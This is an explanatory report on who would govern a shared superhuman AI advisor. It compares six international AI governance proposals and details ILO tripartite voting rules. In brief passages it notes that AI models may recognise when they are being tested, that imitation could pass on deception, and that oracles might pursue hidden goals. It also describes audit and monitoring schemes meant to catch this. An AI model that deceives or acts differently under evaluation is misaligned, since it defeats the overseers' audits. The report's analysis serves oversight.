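# Seats for civil society and other non-state groups in governing a shared superhuman AI advisor

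## What is a shared superhuman AI advisor, and who could be left without a say in running it?

A shared superhuman AI advisor is a still-hypothetical AI system that answers questions better than any human expert, takes no action of its own, and belongs jointly to several parties, most likely governments. These parties would form a consortium, with a board to make its decisions. Most international organisations give votes only to governments, but employers and workers also vote in the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards. On the board of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and people living with the diseases also hold votes. Whether an AI advisor's board should give votes to non-state groups depends first on what the board would control and whom governments would fail to represent.

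### A machine that only answers

Researchers call a system of this kind an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines it as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, compares the oracle with two other designs. A genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts in the world by itself to pursue aims that may be very long-range. An oracle is attractive because its operators can confine it, as it needs only a channel for questions and answers.

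The difference between an AI that answers and one that acts is smaller than it looks. Bostrom noted that each design can more or less imitate the others. If people ask an oracle for the easiest way to bring something about and then follow its instructions exactly, they take the actions a genie would have taken itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, went further in a passage reprinted in *Superintelligence 15*, arguing that a system must pursue goals just to answer well, because it has to plan which knowledge to acquire and choose one answer from an enormous number of possible ones.

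Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tried to meet that objection with a more recent version of the idea. Their paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposes Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts keep track of uncertainty, so an answer is the probability that a statement is true, given the question and its context. The designers would train the system to explain human behaviour rather than imitate it, since imitation can pass on human habits of deception.

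Two features of the design are relevant to Yudkowsky's point. The training objective has a single best solution, and more computing power brings the system closer to it, which the designers count as one of their protections against hidden aims. Operators can also ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist or has no influence, so that an election forecast could not become a way to sway the election. In 2025 the design was a research plan, argued without equations.

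The "superhuman" part is closer to existing. The best models already outscore specialists on exam-style questions in science and mathematics. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives scores of about 95% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level science test, up from 36% in 2023, and 88% on the mathematics test FrontierMath, up from 19% in January 2025. Those scores run only to spring 2026, so they understate the models in use by the end of the year. A fully superhuman advisor would also have to outperform specialists on questions with no answer key.

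### Power without misbehaviour

An oracle can work exactly as its designers intended and still do harm through the people who use it, a risk that Bostrom singled out. Whoever chooses the questions holds part of the power. Computing time is limited, the oracle answers only the questions it is given, and a health ministry and a defence ministry would use the same hour to ask very different ones.

Whoever sees the advisor's answers first gains an advantage over the others. Suppose someone asks it for a list of flaws in the software that runs electricity grids. A government that reads the list a month before its neighbours can repair its own grid and also break into theirs. If all of them read it on the same day, most of that advantage disappears. Much the same is true of a forecast of next year's harvest, or an estimate of the worst terms a rival would accept in a trade negotiation. Seeing the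 questions is useful too, because they show what the asker is worried about.

In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) lists three new kinds of catastrophic risk from AI: destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong actors, and loss of control to the machines. Bengio proposes managing the technology as a global public good. A shared advisor would partly do this, since it would divide the power among the members of the consortium. How much power people outside the consortium had would depend on the rules.

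### What the board would decide

The rules fall under five headings.

1. Who may ask. The board could keep the advisor for member governments, or open it to universities, hospitals, companies or the general public. It would then have to ration computing time among them.

2. Which questions the advisor refuses. A request for a more lethal pathogen is an easy case. Bengio and colleagues also suggest withholding a prediction if releasing it would influence the world against ethical guidelines, and somebody has to write the guidelines. They would also use Scientist AI as a check on other AI systems. In the account in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, it would halt a proposed action whenever the estimated probability of harm passed a set threshold. A lower threshold stops more dangerous actions and more useful ones. Choosing the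 number is a political decision about risk, however good the estimate.

3. Who sees the answers. The options run from the asker alone, through all members at once, to the public after a delay. The board would also have to say whether members may read one another's questions.

4. How the model changes and who audits it. Retraining can shift answers on many subjects at once, without anyone having voted on a single one of them. Auditors would need more than a chat window. One way to test whether a model is being honest, the United Nations panel explains, is to read its internal activations, and outsiders can do that with a closed model only if they get unusually deep access. Models may also recognise that they are under test. At present government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and a board that left auditing to the builder would be in the same position.

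5. Whom the consortium admits or suspends. Suspension works only while the advisor runs on computers that the consortium controls. If the board released the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the system, anyone could run a copy. Nobody could then revoke access or monitor misuse.

The advisor would receive thousands of questions, so its board would probably set general rules on what can be asked, refused and disclosed, and leave single cases to its staff. Major retrainings and expulsions of members would be rare enough for the board to vote on each one. Much of the influence of anyone with a seat would therefore come from drafting the rules and appointing the people who apply them.

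### Whom no government on the board would speak for

From here on, an "unrepresented population" means a group of people that no government on the board speaks for. This can happen in three ways, which need different remedies.

Some people would be represented on the board by a government that ignores or represses them. The Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, are a clear example. Chinese authorities have held very large numbers of them in camps, and if China joined a consortium, the same authorities would vote on their behalf. A government can also neglect a group without meaning to harm it. AI developers build and test for a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, and according to the United Nations panel, models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text. A minister who speaks the majority language may never think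 to raise these problems.

People in states outside the consortium could also be left without a say. If the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies founded it, the more than 200 million people of Nigeria would have no government on the board, though a refusal rule or an undisclosed software flaw could affect them as much as anyone. Most states already depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, so exclusion from the board would continue their existing lack of control.

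Some people have no state, or have one that other states do not recognise. Most Rohingya, a Muslim people from western Myanmar, have no citizenship. Myanmar denies it to them, and Bangladesh, where about a million of them live in camps, does not grant it. Even if both governments joined the consortium, the Rohingya would still have no representative in it. Taiwan is rich and self-governing, but most states do not recognise its government. By the UN panel's figures, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, holds 80% or more of the world market in leading-edge chip production. Yet Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that when the US-led supply-chain initiative Pax Silica grew to 24 signatories in June 2026, Taiwan was not among them and endorsed the principles through a separate joint statement.

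Admitting more states would remove only one of these conditions. A consortium of all 193 UN member states would give Nigeria a say but still leave the Uyghurs and the Rohingya without one.

### How many countries are absent already

The best-known measure of who is left out of international AI governance covers states. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a United Nations advisory body of experts, counted which countries were party to each of a sample of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN system. These were the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20 (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 G7 ministers' statement, and the declarations of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Only the seven G7 countries were party to all seven, and 118 countries were party to none.

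| UN regional group | Countries party to none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and Others | 0 | 29 |
| Eastern European | 1 | 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| African | 48 | 54 |

The choice of sample pushes the number up. The United Nations advisory body left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, two General Assembly resolutions and all purely regional schemes, and it did not count a country as involved merely because it belonged to the European Union or the African Union. Two of the seven texts came from the G7 and the G20, which a country cannot simply decide to join. But the number is also too low as a measure of exclusion, because a country counts as present whatever its government does at home. For example, the Uyghurs count as represented because China signed the Bletchley Declaration.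 The advisory body also said, without giving a figure, that many communities have had no part in discussions of AI governance that affect them.

No newer count has replaced this one. UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence* (2025), a brief from the UN's trade and development agency, repeats the figure of 118 countries and cites the advisory body. In July 2026 the UN scientific panel repeated the figure, citing UNCTAD, but described the countries more loosely as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". That description overstates what the advisory body measured in 2024 and was out of date by July 2026.

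More countries now take part in international meetings on AI. At a summit in India in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations adopted the New Delhi Declaration, according to Fortune (2026), or 89 countries and the EU, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026). By either count, roughly a hundred UN members did not adopt it. In July, all 193 members met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

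These gatherings gave countries little control over anything. The New Delhi text is nonbinding. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that the Geneva coordination scheme cannot bind the United States or China, and that the concentration of chips and AI capability in those two countries limits other countries' influence over the rules. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. Unlike a declaration, a consortium that ran an actual machine would have something to share among its members, so its founders would have more reason to be selective about who joins. Smaller groups are also forming, such as China's World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries have signed.

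### Voice and vote

People whom governments overlook could get a say on the board, if at all, through a non-state actor, meaning any organisation or group that is not a government. Trade unions, NGOs and patients' networks are non-state actors, but so are companies, and AI companies already have access to political leaders. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. When the G7 leaders met at Évian in June 2026, they discussed regulation over a working lunch with technology executives, including the heads of AI firms. The AI for Good Global Commission, a new UN-backed body of about 44 members, pairs heads of state with chief executives, according to Tanner and colleagues. A rule that opened seats to any non-state actor could therefore fill them with the firms that build the models.

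No board has room for every organisation that might want a seat, so institutions that admit non-state actors usually divide them into constituencies, each a defined group that fills one or more seats. Trade unions could be one constituency. People without citizenship could in principle be another, though it is much harder to say who would choose their delegate.

A delegate's powers depend on whether the seat carries a voice or a vote. A voice is the right to attend and speak, which lets the delegate object, propose wording and bring facts that governments would rather leave out. A vote is the right to be counted in the decision.

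The Geneva dialogue let non-state groups state their views. Companies, academics and civil society organisations sat in the same hall as the 193 governments, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments ranked capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop their own AI skills and infrastructure, as the first priority. Most of the other groups put safety first. Their ranking went on the record, but governments did not have to adopt it.

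## Do present plans for shared AI give a vote to anyone but governments?

Six proposals published since 2023 set out who would control a shared AI. Three leave the decisions to states. Of the other three, one would give votes to shareholders, one to companies, researchers and civil society groups alongside states, and one to ordinary citizens drawn by lot. All six are plans to build, license or halt more general AI, rather than an advisor that only answers questions. But the people in charge would decide much the same things as an advisor's board, such as who gets access and how the model changes.

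### Nine founders with 67% of the votes

The most detailed plan for joint ownership is "Intelsat for AGI", which the philosopher William MacAskill published in January 2026. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains the plan and a draft treaty in plain English.

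Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence in the Five Eyes alliance. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of advanced chips. The project would contract one or more companies to build the AI, and members would agree to stop training frontier models outside it.

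Only countries would vote, and their votes would be based on their ownership shares. The United States would hold 52% and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't train their own frontier models. The last 23% would be for sale in stages to other governments, companies and individuals. A company could buy shares and collect profits, but it could not sit on the board of governors, which would consist of countries with more than 1% of the investment.

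With 52% of the votes, the United States could settle ordinary questions alone, as these need a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds. Under the draft treaty, these include which company builds the AI, what limits apply to the document that lays down its behaviour, when to deploy a model, whom to exclude from membership and how to amend the treaty. The nine founders' combined 67% exceeds two-thirds by a third of a percentage point, so if they all agreed, the other shareholders' 33% could not block a decision.

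In the main text, MacAskill also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to any major decision. Four founders could then block the United States, however little equity they held. The draft treaty omits this condition, so the United States and a single investor country with 15% could outvote the eight other founders.

MacAskill does not specify whether shares without votes count in the total from which the two-thirds is calculated. If they do, every share a company buys has the same effect as a vote against any major decision. If they do not, the American portion of the vote grows as companies buy in. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions on equity alone. The same would be true before any of the 23% was sold, if unsold shares carried no votes.

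Countries outside the project would have little or no influence. Half of the 10% set aside for countries in good standing would be divided equally and half by population. If every country qualified, even one as populous as Nigeria would get less than 0.2%. That share might bring only money, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members and gives non-members a portion of the profits instead. Taiwan would fare somewhat better. MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, but would let it invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization.

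The draft treaty has one provision for people whose own government mistreats them. The benefits for a country in good standing include a commitment not to use AI "to persecute people on its own soil". But enforcement is a major decision, so governments would vote on whether one of them had broken this commitment. The treaty gives the people affected no seat and no way to complain.

### Why MacAskill leaves the rest of the world out

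MacAskill calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says he is unhappy about it, but he defends it as feasible. The United States leads in AI and would not, he assumes, join a project in which it had less influence, and the most likely alternative is American control with no partners. He keeps companies off the board to make the project more legitimate and more acceptable to governments. A footnote in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the version he posted on a forum, adds that he has become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to solve the problem of making AI pursue the goals its builders intend.

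The feasibility argument explains the American majority better than it explains why only governments get votes. A trade union federation with 1% of the votes would not have threatened American control of ordinary decisions. It could have mattered in a two-thirds vote, where the founders exceed the threshold by only a third of a percentage point, and that may be enough for a founder to object. MacAskill does not discuss this possibility.

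He took the structure from Intelsat, an organisation that the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up in 1964 to own a global satellite communications system. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. New members together could never hold more than 17%, which kept the American share above half.

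Those rules were temporary, and the definitive agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40%. MacAskill's treaty is also temporary. Members would have to replace it within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. Groups that failed to get a vote at the founding could try again then, although in 1973 the gains went to other member countries.

COMSAT, a private company that the US government had created for the purpose, also managed the Intelsat system for years. Six of its fifteen directors represented the telecommunications carriers, six represented the general public, and the President appointed the other three. The AI company that won the contract MacAskill proposes would have no vote, but it would make many choices about the model without consulting the governors.

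### Plans that leave decisions to states

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single joint project before MacAskill did. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, they suggested that states found one laboratory to develop advanced AI and ban such work everywhere else. The proposal called for broad membership, arguing that countries otherwise left out could use it to influence how AI develops. But it included no voting rule and no seat for anyone other than states. Benefits would go to the signatories. The laboratory could hire outside researchers after security checks, but they would have no say in running it.

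*Taking control* (2023), a later paper on the same consortium, gives experts a larger role in the decision. Under its plan, work on new systems goes ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" have found it safe and beneficial. The paper describes this as democratic oversight, but it would be democratic only to the extent that the leaders answered to voters. The Uyghurs, for example, cannot vote out the government that would represent them.

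Most governments would have no vote either under a treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives control to an Executive Council that at first has two members, the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and each member may veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. The council may invite other parties to debate and show them sensitive information, but only its members decide.

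Scher and colleagues defend the small council because a treaty is easier to adjust when fewer parties have to agree. They also expect the two leading AI powers to have an outsized say in the treaty, whatever its terms. Their treaty is meant to stop a technology, so speed and trust between rivals matter more than they might in a body that shares a technology. The plan is still a warning to anyone who wants seats for NGOs, because negotiators in an emergency may have trouble finding seats even for a country like France.

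### Votes that money can buy

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a model in which non-state groups could vote on the same terms as everyone else, by buying shares. One or more companies would develop AGI, investors all over the world could own shares in them, and the host government would regulate them. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Charities, religious organisations and other NGOs could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest, then decide by internal democratic procedures how to vote those shares.

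Almost none of these groups could afford enough shares to have real influence. A refugee organisation that raised $1 million would own one millionth of a company worth $1 trillion. It might hold an even smaller fraction of the votes, since Bostrom allows for several classes of share. In his illustration, a class A share carries one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares, but the others could be restricted to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with class C going to founders and other key parties. People without citizenship might then be unable to buy shares that carry more than one vote.

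Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, but he compares his model with the alternative of a project run by the US government alone. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. An American project would leave out 95.8% of the world's population, so the coefficient would be about 0.96 even if all Americans had an equal part in it. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide ownership of company stock.

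That comparison favours Bostrom's model only slightly, and against a weak alternative. It also measures who owns stock rather than who has control. If some shares carried a thousand votes each, control would be more unequal than ownership, perhaps by more than the gap between the two figures. Bostrom accepts that a project under the United Nations could include more people, but he doubts that those now in power would ever fund one or that it could move fast enough.

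Forethought, MacAskill's research organisation, prefers a government-led project for another reason. Its *AGI and World Government* argues that company boards were neither designed to govern political power nor tested at it. The head of a company with AGI might outwit its board and largest shareholders, or ignore them. In that case, shares would give an NGO, like any other shareholder, little control.

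### Votes for civil society and for citizens chosen by lot

Only one of the six plans would give organised civil society an equal place with governments. In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025), the legal scholar Judit Bayer proposes a body in which states, companies, researchers and civil society have equal representation. It would license the online connections through which customers use powerful models, and could withdraw a licence from anyone who broke its rules. Bayer includes each group for a practical reason: states bring credibility and enforcement, companies own the technical infrastructure, researchers know the frontier of the field, and civil society holds the others to account.

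The groups would not be fully equal, because states would keep a veto over the foundational standards, though not over technical enforcement. Bayer doesn't specify the number of seats or the majority required, so it is hard to tell what civil society could achieve. If each group held a quarter of the votes, civil society would need at least two of the others to win a simple majority, and companies and the researchers they employ might often vote together. To guard against capture by powerful states and leading AI firms, Bayer proposes rotating seats, open nominations to working groups and a right of appeal. The European Union would launch the organisation, but the plan does not oblige the countries or companies with the most powerful AI to join.

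One Project, an American non-profit group, would bypass both governments and organisations with a Global AI Assembly of citizens chosen by lottery. Experts would brief the citizens, who would set the goals and red lines for AI. A technical body answerable to them would turn these into enforceable standards. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* takes the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, as its model, though governments direct that agency. The group favours choosing people by lot partly because they have no donors to please.

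The citizens would depend on governments for most of their power, because enforcement would come largely from existing laws, taxes and controls on chips, in the hands of the democracies that dominate the chip supply chain. One Project argues that the assembly could work without China. But a lottery held without Beijing's cooperation could hardly include people living in Xinjiang, so the only Uyghurs in it would be those living abroad. The plan also states no rule for dividing places between countries, and that rule would determine how often someone from a small or stateless people was picked.

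| Plan | What the body would do | Who would decide | What non-state groups would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat for AGI (2026) | Build and own AGI | Governments, by equity | Shares without votes |
| MAGIC (2023) | Run the only advanced AI laboratory | Member states, by no stated rule | Research jobs |
| Open global investment (2025) | Build AGI in companies | Shareholders, under the host government's laws | The votes they can afford |
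| Draft superintelligence treaty (2025) | Halt work towards superintelligence | The United States and China, by consensus | No seat on the council |
| International AI Governance Organisation (2025) | License access to powerful models | States, companies, researchers and civil society | Equal representation, subject to a state veto on basic standards |
| Global AI Assembly | Set goals and limits for AI | Citizens chosen by lot | No seats as organisations |

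The plans that offer non-state groups the largest role are also the least specific about votes. MacAskill, by contrast, gives percentages that readers can check and criticise.

### A microphone in Geneva

In existing bodies, non-state groups mostly have a voice rather than a vote. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examined a range of international forums and found that governments had opened their AI diplomacy to companies and NGOs but kept control of the decisions. States still dominated agenda-setting, negotiation and implementation.

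The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance follows this pattern. Governments created it and set its rules in August 2025, when the UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) by consensus. All 193 member states could attend the first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, as did more than 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Non-governmental groups needed accreditation, and eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notes that nobody could attend purely as an individual.

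Accredited groups could get a prominent place on the programme. On the second day, Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of civil society groups active in more than 60 countries, gave a keynote in the segment for senior government figures, but had no vote. In the speech, published as *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), Chima told ministers that the world was rushing to design institutions for AI before it had got the governance of the internet right.

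Governments had no vote there either. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that the Dialogue is a forum for discussion and that its results are summaries by the two co-chairs. The inequality was in who had written the rules and who would write the next ones. Global Partners Digital, which follows digital policy for civil society, rates the forum "partly open" and the barriers to meaningful participation as medium.

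The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, defended the format by arguing that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) calls the process "member state-led" and sees its main strength in bringing all countries together on formally equal terms, with other groups beside them. That equality is worth protecting for a small state, whose diplomats might understandably hesitate to share the floor with a company richer than their country. The Center also notes that including every country tends to weaken agreements to what everyone can accept.

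CADE's *Civil society groups call for more inclusive approach to global AI governance* reports that the groups welcomed the co-chairs' efforts to bring the different sides together, but complained of few chances to engage directly with governments and of uneven attention to human rights. The governments' own speeches support the complaint about rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, an international law journal's blog, found that the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Neither did Japan's or Türkiye's statements, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights explicitly. People whose own government represses them could not count on its delegation to raise the subject.

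Critics also cited the UN's own promises. In April 2026, Derechos Digitales' *Letter to UN AI Global Dialogue Co Chairs* (2026) reminded the organisers that governments had already endorsed "the meaningful participation of all stakeholders" in AI governance. Non-state groups can use that phrase to argue for speaking time or accreditation, but it doesn't promise them a vote, and a government can honour it just by listening to them.

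### Experts and executives

The same UN resolution set up a scientific panel on AI. Its forty experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as government delegates, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*. They are balanced by gender and region and must disclose conflicts of interest. They don't have to repeat a ministry's position, but no group sent them, and none can recall a member who neglects its interests. In 2026 the panel reported that AI models are less safe in languages with little written text, but the speakers of those languages have no delegate on it.

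Company leaders have a more direct route. On the AI for Good Global Commission, chief executives sit beside heads of state. Bayer's argument for including companies applies here, since they control infrastructure that governments cannot reach by themselves. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* criticizes a recent expert statement on AI for calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act while mentioning society only as a beneficiary. The same criticism applies to the commission, which may have the public's interests in mind but is badly placed to learn when it has misjudged them.

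## How do employers and workers vote in the International Labour Organization?

Employers and workers have had votes in the International Labour Organization (ILO) since 1919, whereas the UN's AI dialogue only let companies and unions speak. The ILO's founding rule, called tripartism, gives governments, employers and workers their own votes on its decisions. Governments hold half the votes in its two main bodies, and employers and workers hold a quarter each. Governments therefore cannot adopt a labour treaty by themselves, though any government can decline to ratify one afterwards.

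### Why the founders shared the vote

The ILO came out of the peace talks after the First World War. On 25 January 1919, the Paris Peace Conference agreed to set up a fifteen-member commission on labour. The scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-online attributes the conference's haste to strong pressure from the international labour movement and to the revolution in Russia.

George Barnes, a British delegate, presented the commission's plan in April 1919. His speech and the commission's report are in the Office of the Historian's *Preliminary Peace Conference, Protocol No. 4, Plenary Session of April 11, 1919*. Barnes said that fear of competition from countries with lower wages had sometimes stopped others from improving working conditions. Common standards would ease that fear, he said, but states would not take orders from a higher authority. The commission had therefore mostly given up on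 coercion and relied on publicity, good information and goodwill.

A plan of that kind needed people who knew the factories and could contradict a minister in public. The commission believed industry would trust the new body only if employers and workers could express themselves "with complete frankness and freedom". By diplomatic custom, each country voted as a unit, which would have limited that freedom, so the commission gave every delegate a separate vote.

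The delegations found it harder to agree on how many votes each side should have. The British and Belgians, among others, wanted two votes for each country's government and one each for its employers and workers. They said the new body would draft treaties for national parliaments to approve, and a treaty that most governments opposed would fail there. The French, American, Italian and Cuban delegations wanted governments, employers and workers to have equal voting power. They argued that workers would never trust a body in which governments and employers together outnumbered them three to one.

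Émile Vandervelde, a Belgian socialist, at first leaned towards giving governments, employers and workers a third of the votes each. He changed his mind because a treaty would need two-thirds of the votes, so if all the employers opposed it, the workers would need the support of every government.

The ILO has 187 member countries. If each country's government, employers and workers had one vote each, there would be 561 votes, and a treaty would need two-thirds of them, or 374. Workers and governments together would have exactly 374, so if all the employers opposed a treaty, a single government could block it. Because each government has two votes, there are actually 748 votes, and a treaty needs 499. If all the employers oppose it, the workers need 312 of the 374 government votes and can lose 62.

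This argument depended on governments siding with workers more often than with employers. Vandervelde expected them to do so wherever democracy and unions were strong, though he conceded that they would back the owners if a vital interest of the propertied classes was at stake. He also assumed that workers wanted new laws. Equal thirds would be better for a group that mainly wants to block proposals. Workers voting together would then need only one more vote to defeat a treaty, instead of the 63 more they need under the British plan. The commission chose the British plan by a narrow majority.

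### Four delegates from each country

Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organization* (2021), every member country sends four delegates to the International Labour Conference, which meets at least once a year and adopts the organisation's treaties, known as conventions. Two delegates represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers. The government nominates all four, but it must agree on the employer and worker delegates with the country's most representative employers' and workers' organisations, where these exist.

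Each delegate votes individually, so a Brazilian union leader can vote with a Japanese one and against the Brazilian government, which cannot cast or cancel that vote. Delegates may bring up to two advisers for each agenda item, but an adviser votes only when standing in for the delegate.

In practice, individual delegates soon formed blocs. Harold Butler, the secretary-general of the first Conference, recalled in *The First International Labour Conference, 1919* that the treaty's drafters had probably not foreseen this. Employers' delegates met in Washington the day before the opening, then chose their own candidates and settled a common policy on most questions. The workers, organised by the newly revived International Federation of Trade Unions, did the same.

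Critics complained that the groups imposed too much discipline and stifled individual opinions. Butler thought agreement would have been far harder to reach without them, because they let each side negotiate as a whole. He also credited them with making delegates think less about their country and more about the merits of a proposal.

### What each group can pass or block

The ILO had 187 member countries in June 2026, according to *Historic new protections for platform workers and stronger commitments to gender equality*, a report by the Irish Congress of Trade Unions. If all of them sent full delegations and every delegate voted for or against, a convention would need 499 of the 748 votes to pass, and as few as 250 votes could block it.

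| Delegates voting together | Votes | Can they adopt a convention (499)? | Can they block one (250)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All governments | 374 | No, 125 short | Yes |
| All workers | 187 | No, 312 short | No, 63 short |
| All employers | 187 | No, 312 short | No, 63 short |
| All workers and employers | 374 | No, 125 short | Yes |
| All governments and workers | 561 | Yes | Yes |

A united workers' group needs 63 more votes to block a convention. It could get them from 32 governments, about one in six, if both delegates of each government voted with it. The same is true of employers. Either group can therefore block a convention with modest help, but needs a large majority of governments to pass one that the other opposes.

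Most other matters before the Conference need only a simple majority, which is 375 votes at full attendance. Governments have 374 votes, as do employers and workers combined, so each side is one vote short here too.

The balance is different in the committees, where delegates and their advisers work out the wording of a convention. Boockmann (2000), in *Decision-Making on ILO Conventions and Recommendations*, explains that the rules weight committee votes so that the three groups have equal strength. In a committee with 60 government members, 40 workers and 30 employers, each government vote would count as two, each worker's as three and each employer's as four, so every group would have 120 votes.

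Committees decide by simple majority, and any two united groups can outvote the third. Workers and employers could therefore add a clause to a draft against the wishes of every government, but they would still need at least 125 government votes to get the draft through the full Conference. The two systems are easy to confuse. *UN adopts convention on workplace biological hazards*, an AFP news report by Pedrero, described governments, employers and unions as equally represented in the ILO, which is true in committees but not in the Conference as a whole.

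### Missing delegates

Under Article 4 of the ILO Constitution, if a country names only one of its two non-government delegates, that delegate may sit and speak but not vote. A government therefore can't gain an employer's vote by sending an employer delegate without a worker delegate. If the Conference refuses to admit one of the two over credentials, the proof that a delegate was properly nominated, the other also loses the vote.

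The Constitution gives no reason for the rule, but the rule keeps the number of employers' and workers' votes equal. It also gives employers their own reason to want a union delegate present.

The rule does less to protect employers or workers against governments, because a country that fails to name a delegate for one group keeps both of its government votes. If 20 of the 187 countries failed to name a worker, the Conference would lose 20 worker votes and 20 employer votes. The governments' share would rise from 50% to almost 53%, and they would need 98 votes from the other groups, instead of 125, to adopt a convention. If 94 countries failed to name a worker, governments voting together could adopt conventions without any other votes.

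### Abstaining as a weapon

Far fewer than 748 delegates take part in actual votes. In June 2025, 431 delegates voted or abstained on the convention that Pedrero reported. A year later, 450 did so on a convention on platform work, with 406 in favour, 8 against and 36 abstaining, according to EPLO (2026), an international public-law organisation.

Under the rules in 2000, low turnout could void a vote, because the number of votes cast had to reach half the number of delegates attending. As Boockmann explains, the Conference's standing orders counted only votes for and against, so abstentions did not help to meet this quorum.

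If all 748 delegates had attended in June 2026, the quorum would have been 374. The convention received 414 votes for and against combined, so the vote would have been void if 41 supporters had abstained. To defeat the convention outright, 131 supporters would have had to switch sides. The true quorum was probably lower because some countries send incomplete delegations, but Boockmann is still right that opponents can sometimes do more by abstaining than by voting no.

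Abstaining can also badly weaken employers' opposition to a convention, because the Conference does not count abstentions when it works out whether two-thirds have voted in favour. At full attendance, if all 187 employers voted no and all 187 workers voted yes, the workers would need 312 government votes to pass a convention. If the employers abstained and everyone else voted, the threshold would be 374 of 561 votes, and the workers would need only 187 government votes, half of the government total.

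The workers' delegates proposed counting abstentions towards the quorum, so that anyone hoping to invalidate a vote for lack of a quorum would have to stay out of it altogether. The proposal became part of a package of constitutional changes in 1986. Forty years later, too few states have ratified the changes for them to take effect. The ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) lists the matter as unfinished.

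Delegates also must vote on conventions in public. According to Boockmann, the Conference introduced secret ballots in the late 1970s, mainly to free union and employer delegates from pressure by authoritarian governments. But it does not allow them for decisions that need a two-thirds majority, which include every final vote on a convention. The printed record shows how each delegate voted, so both union members and governments that dislike independent unions can use it to check on union delegates.

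### Fifty-six seats on the Governing Body

The Governing Body is the ILO's closest equivalent to a board and meets three times a year. According to *Key documents*, a guide from the International Organisation of Employers, the Governing Body decides policy and the Conference's agenda, prepares the draft budget and elects the Director-General, who runs the staff.

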